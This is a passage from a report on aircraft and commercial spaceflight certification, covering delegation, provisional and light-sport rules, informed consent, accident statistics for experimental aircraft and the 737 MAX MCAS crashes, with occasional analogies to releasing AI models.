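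The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If both engines have contaminated fuel, or the same mechanic made the same mistake on both, the true probability may be thousands of times higher. The circular therefore tells applicants to pay special attention to events that could damage more than one backup at once.

Fleet data, unlike a test program, can support a rate of one shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours. A manufacturer that seeks this kind of approval for a new airplane and engine without first building up a service record must track and report problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. If no engine shut down in that time, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 1.2 shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours. Makers of approved two-engine airplanes must also normally report their fleets' reliability every month.

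Redundancy does little against a mistake in software, because identical copies produce the same wrong output from the same input. Software also doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate for engineers to look up. Manufacturers instead control how they write and check it. Under DO-178C, the standard they normally use, software has one of five levels, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The objectives include tracing every piece of code back to a written requirement. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. The standard relies on people having specified what each part of the program should do, so regulators are still working out how to certify machine-learning components.

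### Who makes the findings

The applicant shows that the design complies with the regulations and the FAA finds that it does, but both steps can happen inside the same company. U.S. law lets the agency delegate work to qualified private people, and large manufacturers have units of employees, paid by the company, who review drawings, witness tests and make findings on the FAA's behalf.

Without delegation, the FAA would need its own specialists in every technology that manufacturers use, and the people who know a new flight-control system best usually work for the company that designed it. But the company loses money with every month of delay, and its employees know that. Delegation is safest for routine findings, where the method is familiar and the FAA can check a sample. It is riskiest for a novel system, where the FAA most needs outside expertise and is least able to judge whether the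 company is right.

After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individual members of these units. The law also told the agency to emphasize clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond. This instruction was one reason for the new circular.

### After the certificate

A type certificate has no expiration date, but it covers only the approved design. Under Part 21, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, except changes that affect noise. For a major change, the manufacturer has to show that the altered design still complies. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning, the manufacturer must apply for a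 new certificate.

Even swapping one conventional engine for another can take a long time. EASA certified the A380 with Rolls-Royce engines in December 2006 and the version with Engine Alliance engines a year later. The aviation rule classifies a change by its effect on safety, however small the change looks. The same principle would be sensible for AI models but harder to apply, because a developer often cannot tell what further training has affected until it tests the model again.

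Once aircraft are in service, the holder of the type certificate must report certain failures and defects to the FAA. The list has 13 kinds of event, including fires caused by a system fault, engine failures and the loss of more than one hydraulic system. The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable event has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry can delay the report without breaking the deadline.

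If the FAA concludes that an unsafe condition probably exists in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft, or to fly it differently. Owners who miss the deadline cannot legally fly the aircraft. In urgent cases the FAA can ground aircraft until the work is done, as it did with many Boeing 737-9s in January 2024.

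The FAA can also set new requirements for an entire area of design and apply them to airplanes it has already approved. In 1996, a fuel tank exploded on a TWA Boeing 747 shortly after takeoff from New York. Five years later, the FAA ordered manufacturers to review the fuel tanks of most larger turbine airliners certificated since 1958 and to develop any necessary changes, generally within 18 months.

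### Time, cost and the electric air taxi

A new type commonly takes five to nine years to certify. The A380 took a little over eight from its first FAA application to its European certificate. Costs are harder to establish because many of the tests would be necessary even without a regulator, so manufacturers cannot easily separate certification from development. Common estimates are in the tens of millions of dollars for a small private airplane and the hundreds of millions for an airliner.

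Companies developing electric air taxis have found the process especially slow. Their aircraft take off vertically like helicopters and then fly on wings, so neither the airplane rules nor the helicopter rules fit them. The FAA has to assemble a certification basis from several sets of standards and write new criteria for the rest. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Representative Troy Nehls said that "no one has a type certificated (TC) aircraft yet." Company executives complained there that the standards were unclear and the process opaque.

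In 2025, the FAA issued guidance on assembling standards for unusual aircraft, which Inman and colleagues expect to save considerable time. The FAA and four other aviation authorities also agreed to share the means of compliance they accept, so that a company would not have to justify the same test method to each authority separately.

In February 2026, senators from both parties introduced the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act (S. 3885), which has a companion bill in the House (H.R. 7553). Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the FAA would have to publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process, with stable policies on recurring subjects. Within 270 days, it would have to set expected times for the main steps, including its own replies to applicants. It would also have to publish guidance on delegation that separates routine findings from safety-critical ones,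 and say how far companies may rely on industry standards, which the bill leaves the head of the FAA to decide.

The bill would mostly make the process more predictable without changing the level of safety. A Senate committee amended it to say that the timelines are "non-binding." That weakens the promise to industry, but a binding deadline could force the FAA to choose between approving an aircraft on incomplete evidence and rejecting one that might prove safe. The committee approved the amended bill on July 22, 2026, with three senators recorded against it. In early August, the bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate, and the House committee had not acted on its version.

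## Carrying passengers without full certification

Certification takes years, and American law lets some people ride in aircraft that have not yet been certified or never will be. The arrangements differ in who may ride, whether they may pay, what the operator must tell them, and what replaces the type certificate. A light-sport airplane flies on its manufacturer's declaration. A commercial spacecraft can carry a paying customer who has signed a form acknowledging the risk, although no government agency has certified the craft as safe for passengers.

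### Provisional certificates

A manufacturer whose test program is well advanced can ask the FAA for provisional type and airworthiness certificates. The stricter provisional type certificate, for transport airplanes, normally requires that the prototype has flown at least 100 hours and that the manufacturer already holds a type certificate for another transport airplane, so a newcomer cannot get it.

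Under section 91.317 of the federal aviation regulations, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the operator can then use the aircraft only for flights needed for full certification, crew training, sales demonstrations, market surveys, instrument checks and service testing. An experimental certificate also covers many of these uses. Carrying the public for pay requires special authorization from the head of the FAA's flight standards office.

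The operator may carry people with "a proper interest" in the permitted flying, such as a customer's pilots, and people whom the manufacturer and the FAA have both specifically approved. It must tell each of them that the aircraft is provisionally certificated. If either the manufacturer or the FAA decides that safe operation requires a change, nobody may fly the aircraft until the company has made the change and had it approved. The manufacturer's decision can therefore ground the aircraft without an airworthiness directive.

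Gulfstream's G650, a long-range business jet, received a provisional type certificate in November 2011 and a full one in September 2012. The provisional certificate let the company start fitting out customers' cabins while it finished the remaining work. A limited preview of an AI model resembles this provisional stage, except that the developer usually decides alone who takes part.

### Light-sport aircraft

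Light-sport aircraft, a category the FAA created in 2004, never need a type certificate. Instead, the manufacturer declares that the aircraft meets a consensus standard. Manufacturers, pilots and other interested people write these standards, mostly through the standards body ASTM International, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

Under the eCFR text of July 2026, the manufacturer's declaration must cover the design and also state that the manufacturer built the aircraft under a quality system that meets the standard, tested it on the ground and in the air, and found it safe to operate. The manufacturer must also commit to monitoring safety problems, correcting them through "safety directives," and giving the FAA unrestricted access to its facilities on request. The FAA inspects the aircraft's condition but does not itself determine whether the design complies.

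A safety directive has legal force even though a private company issues it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required an owner to comply unless the issuer agreed to a different fix or the FAA granted a waiver because the issuer had not followed the consensus standard.

The FAA's 2025 rule widened the light-sport category. Previously, a light-sport airplane could have two seats, one piston engine, a top speed of 120 knots and, unless it was a seaplane, a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds. Since July 24, 2026, it can have four seats, fly at up to 250 knots and use any number or type of engines. It has no set weight limit, but it must be able to fly as slowly as 61 knots without stalling. Helicopters and winged aircraft that take off vertically can also qualify.

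A private owner can take friends along but cannot sell them seats. The operator must tell everyone on board that the aircraft does not meet the requirements for a standard certificate. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a flight-training company's 2026 copy of the rules, still includes this duty. In 2010, owners could charge only for towing and flight training. In 2023, the FAA proposed adding limited aerial work, and the final rule allowed jobs that the manufacturer declares safe. The draft scope of ASTM's *New Specification for Non-Fatigue Aerial Work for Light Sport Category Aircraft* includes banner towing, photography, surveying, traffic reporting and hauling fuel in Alaska, but not passenger service.

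The FAA argued that a more attractive light-sport category would make flying safer, because some buyers who would otherwise choose an experimental aircraft would choose one built to a standard. The economist Dourado praised this reasoning in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, an essay on the 2023 proposal, and added that cheaper approval would let manufacturers improve their designs faster. He thinks requiring type certificates for four-seat airplanes was probably a mistake from the start. But the change can also reduce safety, because a company that would once have sought a type certificate for a four-seater can now declare compliance instead. The overall effect depends partly on how many buyers would otherwise have chosen an experimental aircraft and how many would have chosen a type-certificated one.

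### Lessons, historic flights and air taxis

Paid lessons in experimental aircraft raise a legal problem because the student pays to be on board. In its final rule, the FAA (2024) treated flight training as carrying a person for compensation or hire. The dispute began with Warbird Adventures, a Florida company that gave paid instruction in a Second World War P-40 fighter. The FAA ordered it to stop in 2020, and a federal appeals court sided with the agency the next year. By the FAA's reasoning, even people who hired an instructor to teach them in their own homebuilt aircraft needed permission. Congress then exempted most of them.

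The FAA then proposed a general solution, now section 91.326, in *Public Aircraft Logging of Flight Time, Training in Certain Aircraft Holding Special* (2023). According to Angle of Attack's *Exception to Operating Certain Aircraft for the Purposes of Flight Training*, anyone who gives lessons in an experimental aircraft normally needs a "letter of deviation authority" from the FAA. The main exception, for owners who learn in their own aircraft, is sensible because someone who has just built or bought an unusual airplane is likely to be safer with lessons in it. The duty to tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental still applies.

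The FAA grants exemptions that let operators, often museums or nonprofit foundations, charge passengers for flights in particular historic aircraft, such as a wartime bomber. It calls this a Living History Flight Experience. The FAA expects the applicant to show that the aircraft is historically significant and that no aircraft with a standard certificate could offer a similar ride. The exemption sets conditions on maintenance, crew training and what operators must tell passengers about the risk before they board. Anyone may buy a ticket, but the exemption covers only the named operator and aircraft. The FAA can withdraw it, as it did from the Collings Foundation in 2020 after a B-17 crashed.

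The newest exception is for electric air taxis, whose makers have struggled to obtain type certificates. President Trump ordered a pilot program in June 2025. The government chose eight projects from more than 30 proposals on March 9, 2026, according to EVXL's *DOT & FAA Select 8 eVTOL Projects Across 26 States* (2026). The aviation magazine FLYING reports that the program will last three years. The FAA's *eIPP Announcement Fact Sheet* lists public bodies, such as the Texas and Florida transportation departments, as the lead partners working with manufacturers.

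The program mainly adds commercial work to what an ordinary experimental certificate allows. AIN's *FAA eVTOL Integration Pilot Program Flips Script* (2026) describes plans for cargo and medical missions before the aircraft have type certificates and the FAA has finished the rules for them. EVXL expected some flights to have paying customers. The usual limits on experimental aircraft forbid most paid carriage, so a project that sells seats would need an exemption or similar permission.

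The FAA requires an "acceptable level of safety" that it can adapt to each aircraft, operation and region, according to *DOT and FAA Announce eIPP Participants* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The agency will use data from the flights to write its rules. A flexible standard makes sense for aircraft this varied, but passengers cannot tell from it how the risk compares with flying on an airliner.

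### Paying passengers on uncertified spacecraft

Commercial human spaceflight, which the FAA also regulates, differs most from the aviation pattern. A company needs a license to launch, and the license allows it to charge passengers. The FAA examines the danger to the public before granting a license, but it does not certify the vehicle as safe for the people inside. Blue Origin, SpaceX and Virgin Galactic have all carried private citizens under these rules.

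The regulations call these customers "space flight participants." The operator's duties toward them date from the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006). Under the current text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Space Flight Requirements*, the operator must tell each participant the following before taking any money or agreeing to fly them:

- The U.S. government has not certified the launch vehicle, or any reentry vehicle, as safe for carrying people.
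- The mission has certain known hazards that could cause death, serious injury or disability, and others that nobody knows about.
- A certain number of people have flown in space on government and private vehicles, and some of them have died or suffered serious injury.
- The operator's own vehicle has a particular record of flights and serious mishaps, which the company may or may not have taken steps to correct.

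All of this must be in writing and clear to someone with no specialized education. Before the flight, participants must also have a chance to ask questions aloud. They then sign and date a consent form that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are on board voluntarily. By statute, the FAA must also give them any relevant risk information it gathered when setting the company's insurance requirements.

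The operator must also flight-test the complete vehicle before any participant boards, and train participants to handle smoke, fire and loss of cabin pressure, and to get out in an emergency. Participants waive their claims against the government. They and the company also waive claims against each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). An injured participant may therefore have little chance of compensation.

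Rocket developers can also apply for an experimental permit, which follows the aviation model much more closely. The FAA's *Experimental Permits for Reusable Suborbital Rockets* lists the allowed purposes as research and development, showing compliance to obtain a license, and crew training. The holder may not carry any person or property for compensation or hire, and does not get the government indemnification against very large claims that a licensed operator can receive. In return, the FAA must decide within 120 days of a complete application, compared with 180 days for a license.

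An unpaid participant may ride under a permit after receiving the same warnings. Under FindLaw's *51 U.S.C. § 50906*, a company can hold a permit and a license at once, so it can keep testing under the permit after it starts selling seats on licensed flights.

Regulators must find an airliner's design safe for the people on board before anyone can sell seats on it, but permission to sell seats on a spacecraft depends mainly on their assessment of the risk to everyone else.

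### Eight extensions

Congress chose this arrangement in 2004. It gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on board but postponed most uses of that authority for eight years, so that a new industry could gain experience first. Congress has since extended this "learning period" eight times.

| Law enacted | Date from which the FAA may propose general rules on occupant safety |
|---|---|
| December 23, 2004 | December 23, 2012 |
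| February 14, 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| September 30, 2015 | April 1, 2016 |
| November 25, 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| September 30, 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
| December 26, 2023 | March 9, 2024 |
| March 8, 2024 | May 11, 2024 |
| May 16, 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| December 23, 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

Based on these dates, the limit appears to have lapsed for five days in May 2024. Congress had not changed the end date again by November 17, 2026, when the Congressional Research Service last updated *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). The end date, January 1, 2028, is only when the FAA may start proposing general rules, so participants will probably fly without them for some time afterward.

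The FAA can already restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board during a commercial flight, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of death or serious injury to someone on board. The agency must describe the event to justify the restriction. It issued no new rules after the one accident that qualified, a fatal test flight in 2014. By contrast, the FAA can impose special conditions on an airliner without waiting for an accident.

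Nobody has agreed on how to tell when the industry is ready for rules. In 2017, the FAA suggested indicators such as people's reasons for flying and the industry's size and safety, but it set no targets. In 2023, the RAND Corporation found in an independent review ordered by Congress that the indicators were too vague for a valid assessment. RAND recommended letting the limit expire, and the FAA told Congress that both the agency and the industry were ready.

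Spaceflight operators on the FAA's advisory committee all disagreed, saying the learning period was crucial. The committee thought readiness would come only with routine flights, which "could take decades." In April 2025, another industry committee reported that it did not find "an urgent need for a new safety framework."

Voluntary standards have also been slow to appear. The FAA called progress "not as advanced as expected," and RAND did not find that the learning period had helped. The 2025 committee replied that the pace might match the industry's minimal growth. That may be true, but it is a weak argument for waiting. If few flights lead to few standards and regulators must wait for standards, Congress could keep extending the limit indefinitely.

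The Congressional Research Service also describes an old conflict in the FAA's role. The agency has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it. Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a high-profile accident.

### Is informed consent enough?

One argument for informed consent is that passengers choose to take part in a rare and obviously dangerous activity, as mountaineers do. SpaceNews describes the written warnings as part of an effort to protect the uninvolved public without stifling a new industry. Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Learning Period and Informed Consent*, an advocacy paper, argues that analysis gives "comfort" but not real safety, and that companies will learn more from tens, then hundreds, then thousands of flights. On this view, regulators should forbid practices that have proved unsafe and leave the rest alone.

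This argument is stronger for spacecraft than for airliners. When the FAA wrote special conditions for the A380, it could draw on decades of experience with similar airplanes. Commercial spacecraft are few and differ greatly from one another, so an early rule could easily favor the wrong design. A SpaceX executive has warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage."

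But customers also have little evidence on which to judge the risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people on board by May 2025. One of the 36 suborbital missions ended in catastrophe, a rate of 2.78%, and none of the 15 orbital missions did. As with an airliner's test flights, a short clean record is weak evidence of safety. With no catastrophes in 15 orbital missions, the 95% upper bound on the risk of one is about 18% per mission, so the record alone cannot rule out a risk of one in six.

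Engineers have reasons to think the true figure is far lower. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated probability of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. But that estimate comes from analysis of the design, and most customers could not check it. The consent rules do not require the operator to give customers such an estimate.

The warnings may also be too general. *FAA's Informed Consent Rules Leave Space Tourists Flying Blind*, a critique by the law firm Procido LLP, objects that the FAA requires disclosure only at a "general system level" and does not adequately cover health effects that appear months or years later. *Space Safety Certifications*, from Ground Based Space Matters, points out that the warnings can confuse customers because NASA certifies some vehicles for its own missions, under different laws and standards from the FAA's. A customer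 may read that SpaceX's capsule has NASA certification and then receive a notice that the U.S. government has not certified it as safe.

Consent also does not protect bystanders. Spaceflight law protects them separately, and the learning period does not restrict the FAA's power to do so. The licensing rules generally cap the expected number of public casualties at 0.0001 per launch and the risk to any one member of the public at one in a million. No comparable numerical limit applies to paying participants. Some crew rules also protect people on the ground. For example, pilots must train to direct the vehicle away from the public if they have to abandon it. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA proposed changes to its rules on aborting flights and on reentry risk in November 2026, ahead of a broader licensing overhaul in 2027.

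Informed consent for AI models would have the same gap. A developer could ask its customers to accept the risks of an unfinished model in writing, but if a customer used the model to attack someone else's computer, the computer's owner would not have agreed to those risks. Protecting that owner would require limits on the release itself.

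## Accident rates of experimental and certified aircraft

Amateur-built aircraft have more accidents than certified aircraft doing similar flying. The most detailed evidence is in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents. In 2010, amateur-built aircraft had 5.27 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while a comparison group of mostly type-certificated aircraft had 1.56. The rates for all accidents were 21.17 and 9.49. Over the whole decade, the gap in fatal accident rates was slightly wider, at about four to one.

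In 2010, amateur-built aircraft had 2.5 times as many fatal accidents per aircraft as the other group. The gap per hour flown was larger because the average amateur-built aircraft flew about 42 hours that year, compared with about 58 for the average aircraft in the other group.

### The 2012 study

To make the comparison fairer, the NTSB limited its comparison group to single-engine piston airplanes, piston helicopters, gliders and balloons on personal and business flights. The agency thought it had probably undercounted the group's flying, which would make certified aircraft look more dangerous than they were. But it did not filter the amateur-built accidents by type of flight, so they include some from lessons, air shows and races, which could bias the comparison the other way. The hours for both groups are estimates from a voluntary FAA survey. Many accident records also listed the wrong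 status, and the NTSB had to remove 324 aircraft from the amateur-built list and add 46.

The causes of fatal accidents differed in frequency between the two groups. From 2001 to 2010, engine failures accounted for 15% of fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft and 8.5% in the comparison group. For loss of control in flight, the shares were 44% and 30%. For weather, they were 3% and 16%, probably because fewer amateur-built aircraft are allowed to fly in cloud. If the overall fatal accident rate was four times as high for amateur-built aircraft, they had about seven times as many fatal engine failures per hour as the comparison group but slightly fewer fatal weather accidents. The FAA does not ask amateur builders for a stress analysis, but structural failures were uncommon, perhaps because most builders now assemble kits from established companies.

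Amateur-built aircraft are also more likely to have their accidents early in their service. Among accident aircraft with recorded flight hours, 152 of 1,622 amateur-built ones had flown fewer than ten hours, compared with 18 of 6,450 in the other group. Part of this difference arises because the amateur-built fleet had more new aircraft, having grown by more than a quarter during the decade while the other fleet did not grow. In addition, a factory pilot usually makes the first flights in a new Cessna.

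From 2002 to 2004, more than 1% of homebuilt aircraft had an accident on their first flight, and 3.3% had one within their first 40 hours, according to a University of Tennessee thesis cited in Hoeltken's *The 10,000 Hour Flight Test Programme*, an essay on certifying light aircraft. The second figure works out at about 80 accidents per 100,000 hours, roughly four times the 2010 rate for the whole amateur-built fleet.

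The NTSB investigated in detail every 2011 accident involving an amateur-built aircraft. There were 224, involving 227 aircraft. Fifty-four of the accidents were fatal, killing 67 people, and 34 accidents happened during the required test phase. More than half of the aircraft (125) belonged to people who had bought them used. Fourteen accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft, and ten on the first flight of a newly built one.

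To learn about owners who had not crashed, the agency analyzed 4,923 usable responses to a survey that the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) ran that summer. Only 24% of respondents had bought their aircraft used. If people who were still building are left out, this would suggest that owners of used aircraft crash about three times as often as builders. The NTSB did not draw that conclusion. The survey was voluntary, and the FAA's registry does not show which owners built their own aircraft.

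Limited knowledge of the aircraft would easily explain a higher risk for people who buy home-built aircraft than for those who build them. A builder knows the fuel system from installing it, but a buyer may not even get a flight manual, because nobody checks that the builder wrote one. Someone who downloads an AI model's weights and runs it with new tools can similarly know much less about the model than its developer does.

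Pilots in the amateur-built aircraft accidents had more total flight experience than those in the comparison group, with a median of 1,000 hours against 810, but less experience in the type they crashed, with a median of 61 hours against 152. In the survey, 64% of people who had finished a kit said they had trained for the new type before their first flight. The NTSB suspected that pilots who skipped this training were overrepresented in the accidents.

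It made 12 recommendations to the FAA and four to the EAA. It wanted the FAA to:

- require a test of the fuel system before certification, as Canada does;
- review each builder's flight-test plan in advance, and the results and flight manual before the aircraft leaves the test phase;
- clarify when a second pilot may help with test flights;
- review an aircraft's limitations and supporting documents when it changes hands;
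- make it easier for pilots to find paid lessons in experimental aircraft;
- record the kit or design of each aircraft in the registry.

Several of these would have brought experimental status closer to certification by having an official check evidence at more points. The FAA adopted the second-pilot idea in 2014 but still does not require an official to review test results.

### Newer figures

Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft have fallen by almost half since the study. AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows* reports 51 in fiscal 2014, which ended that September. EAA counted 39 in fiscal 2022 and 28 in 2023. The total was 29 in 2024, according to AVweb's *Experimental Aircraft Show Improved Safety Stats*, and 29 again in 2025, according to EAA (2026). The improvement seems to have stalled after 2023. Flying's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in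 General Aviation Accidents for 2023* reports that total accidents in amateur-built airplanes, fatal and nonfatal, rose in 2023 from 145 the year before.

These are counts, so they don't show whether flying an amateur-built aircraft became safer or people flew less. The winter issue of GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), from a joint committee of government and industry, explains that the safety goal for experimental aircraft is also a count, based on the average of the previous three years. Owners could therefore meet it by flying less. EAA says that flight hours have increased. If amateur-built aircraft now fly at least the 0.9 million hours a year they flew in 2010, 29 fatal accidents amount to a rate of at most about 3.2 per 100,000 hours, well below the 2010 figure.

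Other private flying became safer too. General aviation is, roughly, all civil flying except airlines and charter. FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) puts its fatal accident rate at 0.83 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2017. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's preliminary figure for 2025 is 0.61, and the summer issue of its *FlySafe Flyer* (2026) estimated 0.52 for fiscal 2026 as of late August. Amateur-built aircraft had 21% of general aviation's fatal accidents in 2011 and about 18% in 2024, so their safety relative to the rest of general aviation has improved only a little.

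For certified private aircraft alone, the best figure is still the NTSB's from 2010, 1.56 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 0.64 for noncommercial airplanes in 2024, but this group includes homebuilts. It also flew about 22 million hours, nearly three times as many as the NTSB's comparison group, so comparing the two rates would exaggerate the progress.

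Scheduled airlines have much lower accident rates. In the 2010s, U.S. passenger airlines flew roughly 170 million hours and had two accidents that killed a passenger, with one death in each. That decade was unusually safe, and it does not include the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people.

The accident rate for commercial human spaceflight can be calculated per mission, but not per flight hour, from the available data. One catastrophe in 36 suborbital missions is consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7 per mission. Noncommercial airplanes had about one fatal accident per 156,000 flight hours in 2024.

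| Kind of flying | Fatal accidents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur-built experimental aircraft | 5.27 per 100,000 hours | 2010 |
| Similar aircraft, mostly type-certificated | 1.56 per 100,000 hours | 2010 |
| Noncommercial airplanes of any status | 0.64 per 100,000 hours | 2024 |
| All general aviation | 0.57 per 100,000 hours | 2024 |
| U.S. scheduled passenger airlines (passenger deaths) | About 0.001 per 100,000 hours | 2010–2019 |
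| Suborbital spaceflight with people on board | 1 in 36 missions | To May 2025 |

These statistics contain almost no data on manufacturers' prototypes, the experimental aircraft most like an AI model under test. AVweb's breakdown of the 37 fatal accidents in experimental aircraft in fiscal 2024 includes one research-and-development aircraft. The accident rate of such aircraft can't be calculated without knowing how many hours they flew.

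### How much is the certificate's doing?

An airline flight differs from a recreational flight in a homebuilt aircraft in nearly everything that affects safety. The airline has two professional pilots who train regularly, mechanics working to an approved program, dispatchers, and usually long runways. The law requires much of this through the airline's own certificate, not the aircraft's. If private owners flew airliners alone and maintained them casually, the aircraft's type certificate would still be valid, but their accident rate would probably be higher than an airline's.

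Crop spraying shows how much an aircraft's use affects its accident rate. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA 2024 General Aviation Activity Surveys Released with Hours Flown by Ag* gives a rate of 1.37 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2024, more than twice the rate for noncommercial airplanes. Most spray planes have some kind of type certificate and a professional pilot, but they fly heavily loaded and a few feet above the ground.

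Pilots matter at least as much as the aircraft. AIN reports that 98 of the 139 fatal accidents in noncommercial airplanes in 2024 had pilot-related causes and 21 had mechanical ones. *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* (Walsh, 2026) attributes 44% of deaths in general aviation airplanes from 2016 to 2025 to loss of control in flight. Certification can affect pilot-related accidents too, because the rules for certified airplanes also cover how they behave near a stall and what warning the pilot gets. A forgiving design may prevent an accident that investigators would otherwise have blamed on the pilot.

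Light-sport aircraft are a closer comparison for amateur-built aircraft, because similar people fly both for similar purposes. Dourado reproduces FAA data in which amateur-built aircraft had about twice the fatal accident rate of factory-built light-sport aircraft in most years. Neither group has type certificates, so type certification cannot explain the difference. It might come from factory assembly, consensus standards or the low speeds then required of light-sport aircraft.

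A fair test of type certification would compare certified and uncertified aircraft of the same design, age and standard of maintenance, flown on the same kinds of trip by pilots with equal hours in the type. Some popular models come close because they exist in both amateur-built and factory-built light-sport versions, but comparing those would test the light-sport system, not type certification. The NTSB study controls for the kind of aircraft and partly for the kind of flying. It reports pilots' experience but doesn't adjust the rates for it. I therefore consider the gap of three or four to one good evidence that amateur-built flying is riskier, but weak evidence of how much risk a type certificate removes.

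### Certification and innovation

Certification may also make flying less safe by keeping better designs off the market, an effect that accident rates do not show. Dourado blames certification for much of the stagnation in small aircraft. The government tightened the requirements in 1945 and 1965, and manufacturers then had little reason to pay for certifying new models when they could go on building old ones. New ideas went instead into experimental aircraft, whose builders used composite materials for decades before Boeing made an airliner mostly of them. The FAA accepts that excessive requirements can reduce safety by keeping out equipment that would help.

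Fleet figures are consistent with part of this. Between 2001 and 2010, the number of active amateur-built aircraft rose from 16,700 to 21,300, while the NTSB's comparison group stayed at about 132,000. In the EAA survey, 45% of kit builders said they used a kit to save money and 39% said they wanted better performance. But kits replaced very little of the lost flying. Over the decade, the comparison group's annual hours fell by 4 million, while amateur-built hours rose by about 0.1 million.

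The second tightening of the rules, in 1965, also cannot easily explain the collapse in deliveries, which began more than a decade later. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Fuel prices, recessions and lawsuits over old aircraft probably contributed, and Congress limited the lawsuits in 1994. Certification costs may still have slowed the recovery by making new designs hard to justify at low volumes.

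Hoeltken disputes some enthusiasts' claim that homebuilts prove certification unnecessary. He says homebuilts get more testing than certified designs, because each one has to fly its own 25 or 40 test hours. He estimates that a certification program for the RV-7, a popular two-seat kit, might need 200 to 300 test hours, whereas 500 homebuilt copies would fly at least 12,500 between them. A manufacturer could not afford to pay professionals for that much testing, and the amateur system works only because builders do it for free.

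Hoeltken also explains why those hours are weaker evidence than they seem. The tester is usually the person who built the aircraft, seldom has test-pilot training, and may lack calibrated instruments. RV-7 owners have reported best glide speeds ranging from 80 to 95 knots, largely because of errors in the airspeed readings. On an early version of the Long-EZ, another homebuilt design, rain disrupted the smooth airflow over an accurately built front wing and made the nose drop. A badly built front wing had no smooth airflow to disrupt, so a worse-built aircraft could show fewer problems in testing.

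## Accidents in which certification status was at issue

Accident investigations can sometimes show whether a particular aircraft deserved its legal status, which accident rates cannot do because they compare whole groups of aircraft. Investigators can judge this because they examine company emails and regulators' files as well as wreckage. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX, a certified airliner. Two of them crashed within two years of the model entering service.

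### The two 737 MAX crashes

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model, the 737-8, on March 8, 2017, and it was carrying airline passengers by May. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The world average was one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities. The MAX had made well under a million flights by the second crash, so its rate was more than five times the average.

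Both crashes involved a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the MAX had larger engines in a different position, and that Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could no longer recover.

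The passengers had no warning that their airplane was unusual, because the law does not require one for an aircraft with a standard certificate. Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed.

The certificate was only part of the cause. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). A mechanic had installed the faulty sensor, a refurbished part, the day before the crash. On the next flight, a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. But the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 never learned of it.

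### An old certificate for a new airplane

In June 2012 Boeing asked the FAA to amend the original 737's 1967 type certificate to cover the 737 MAX, instead of applying for a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess only the parts of a design that it changes and any parts that the change affects. It can also keep to an older requirement if the new one would add little safety or be impractical. The rules that applied to the MAX therefore ranged in date from 1967 to 2012.

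One exception concerned cockpit warnings. Most airliners with new type certificates since 1982 have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing persuaded the FAA that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, suggests that such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

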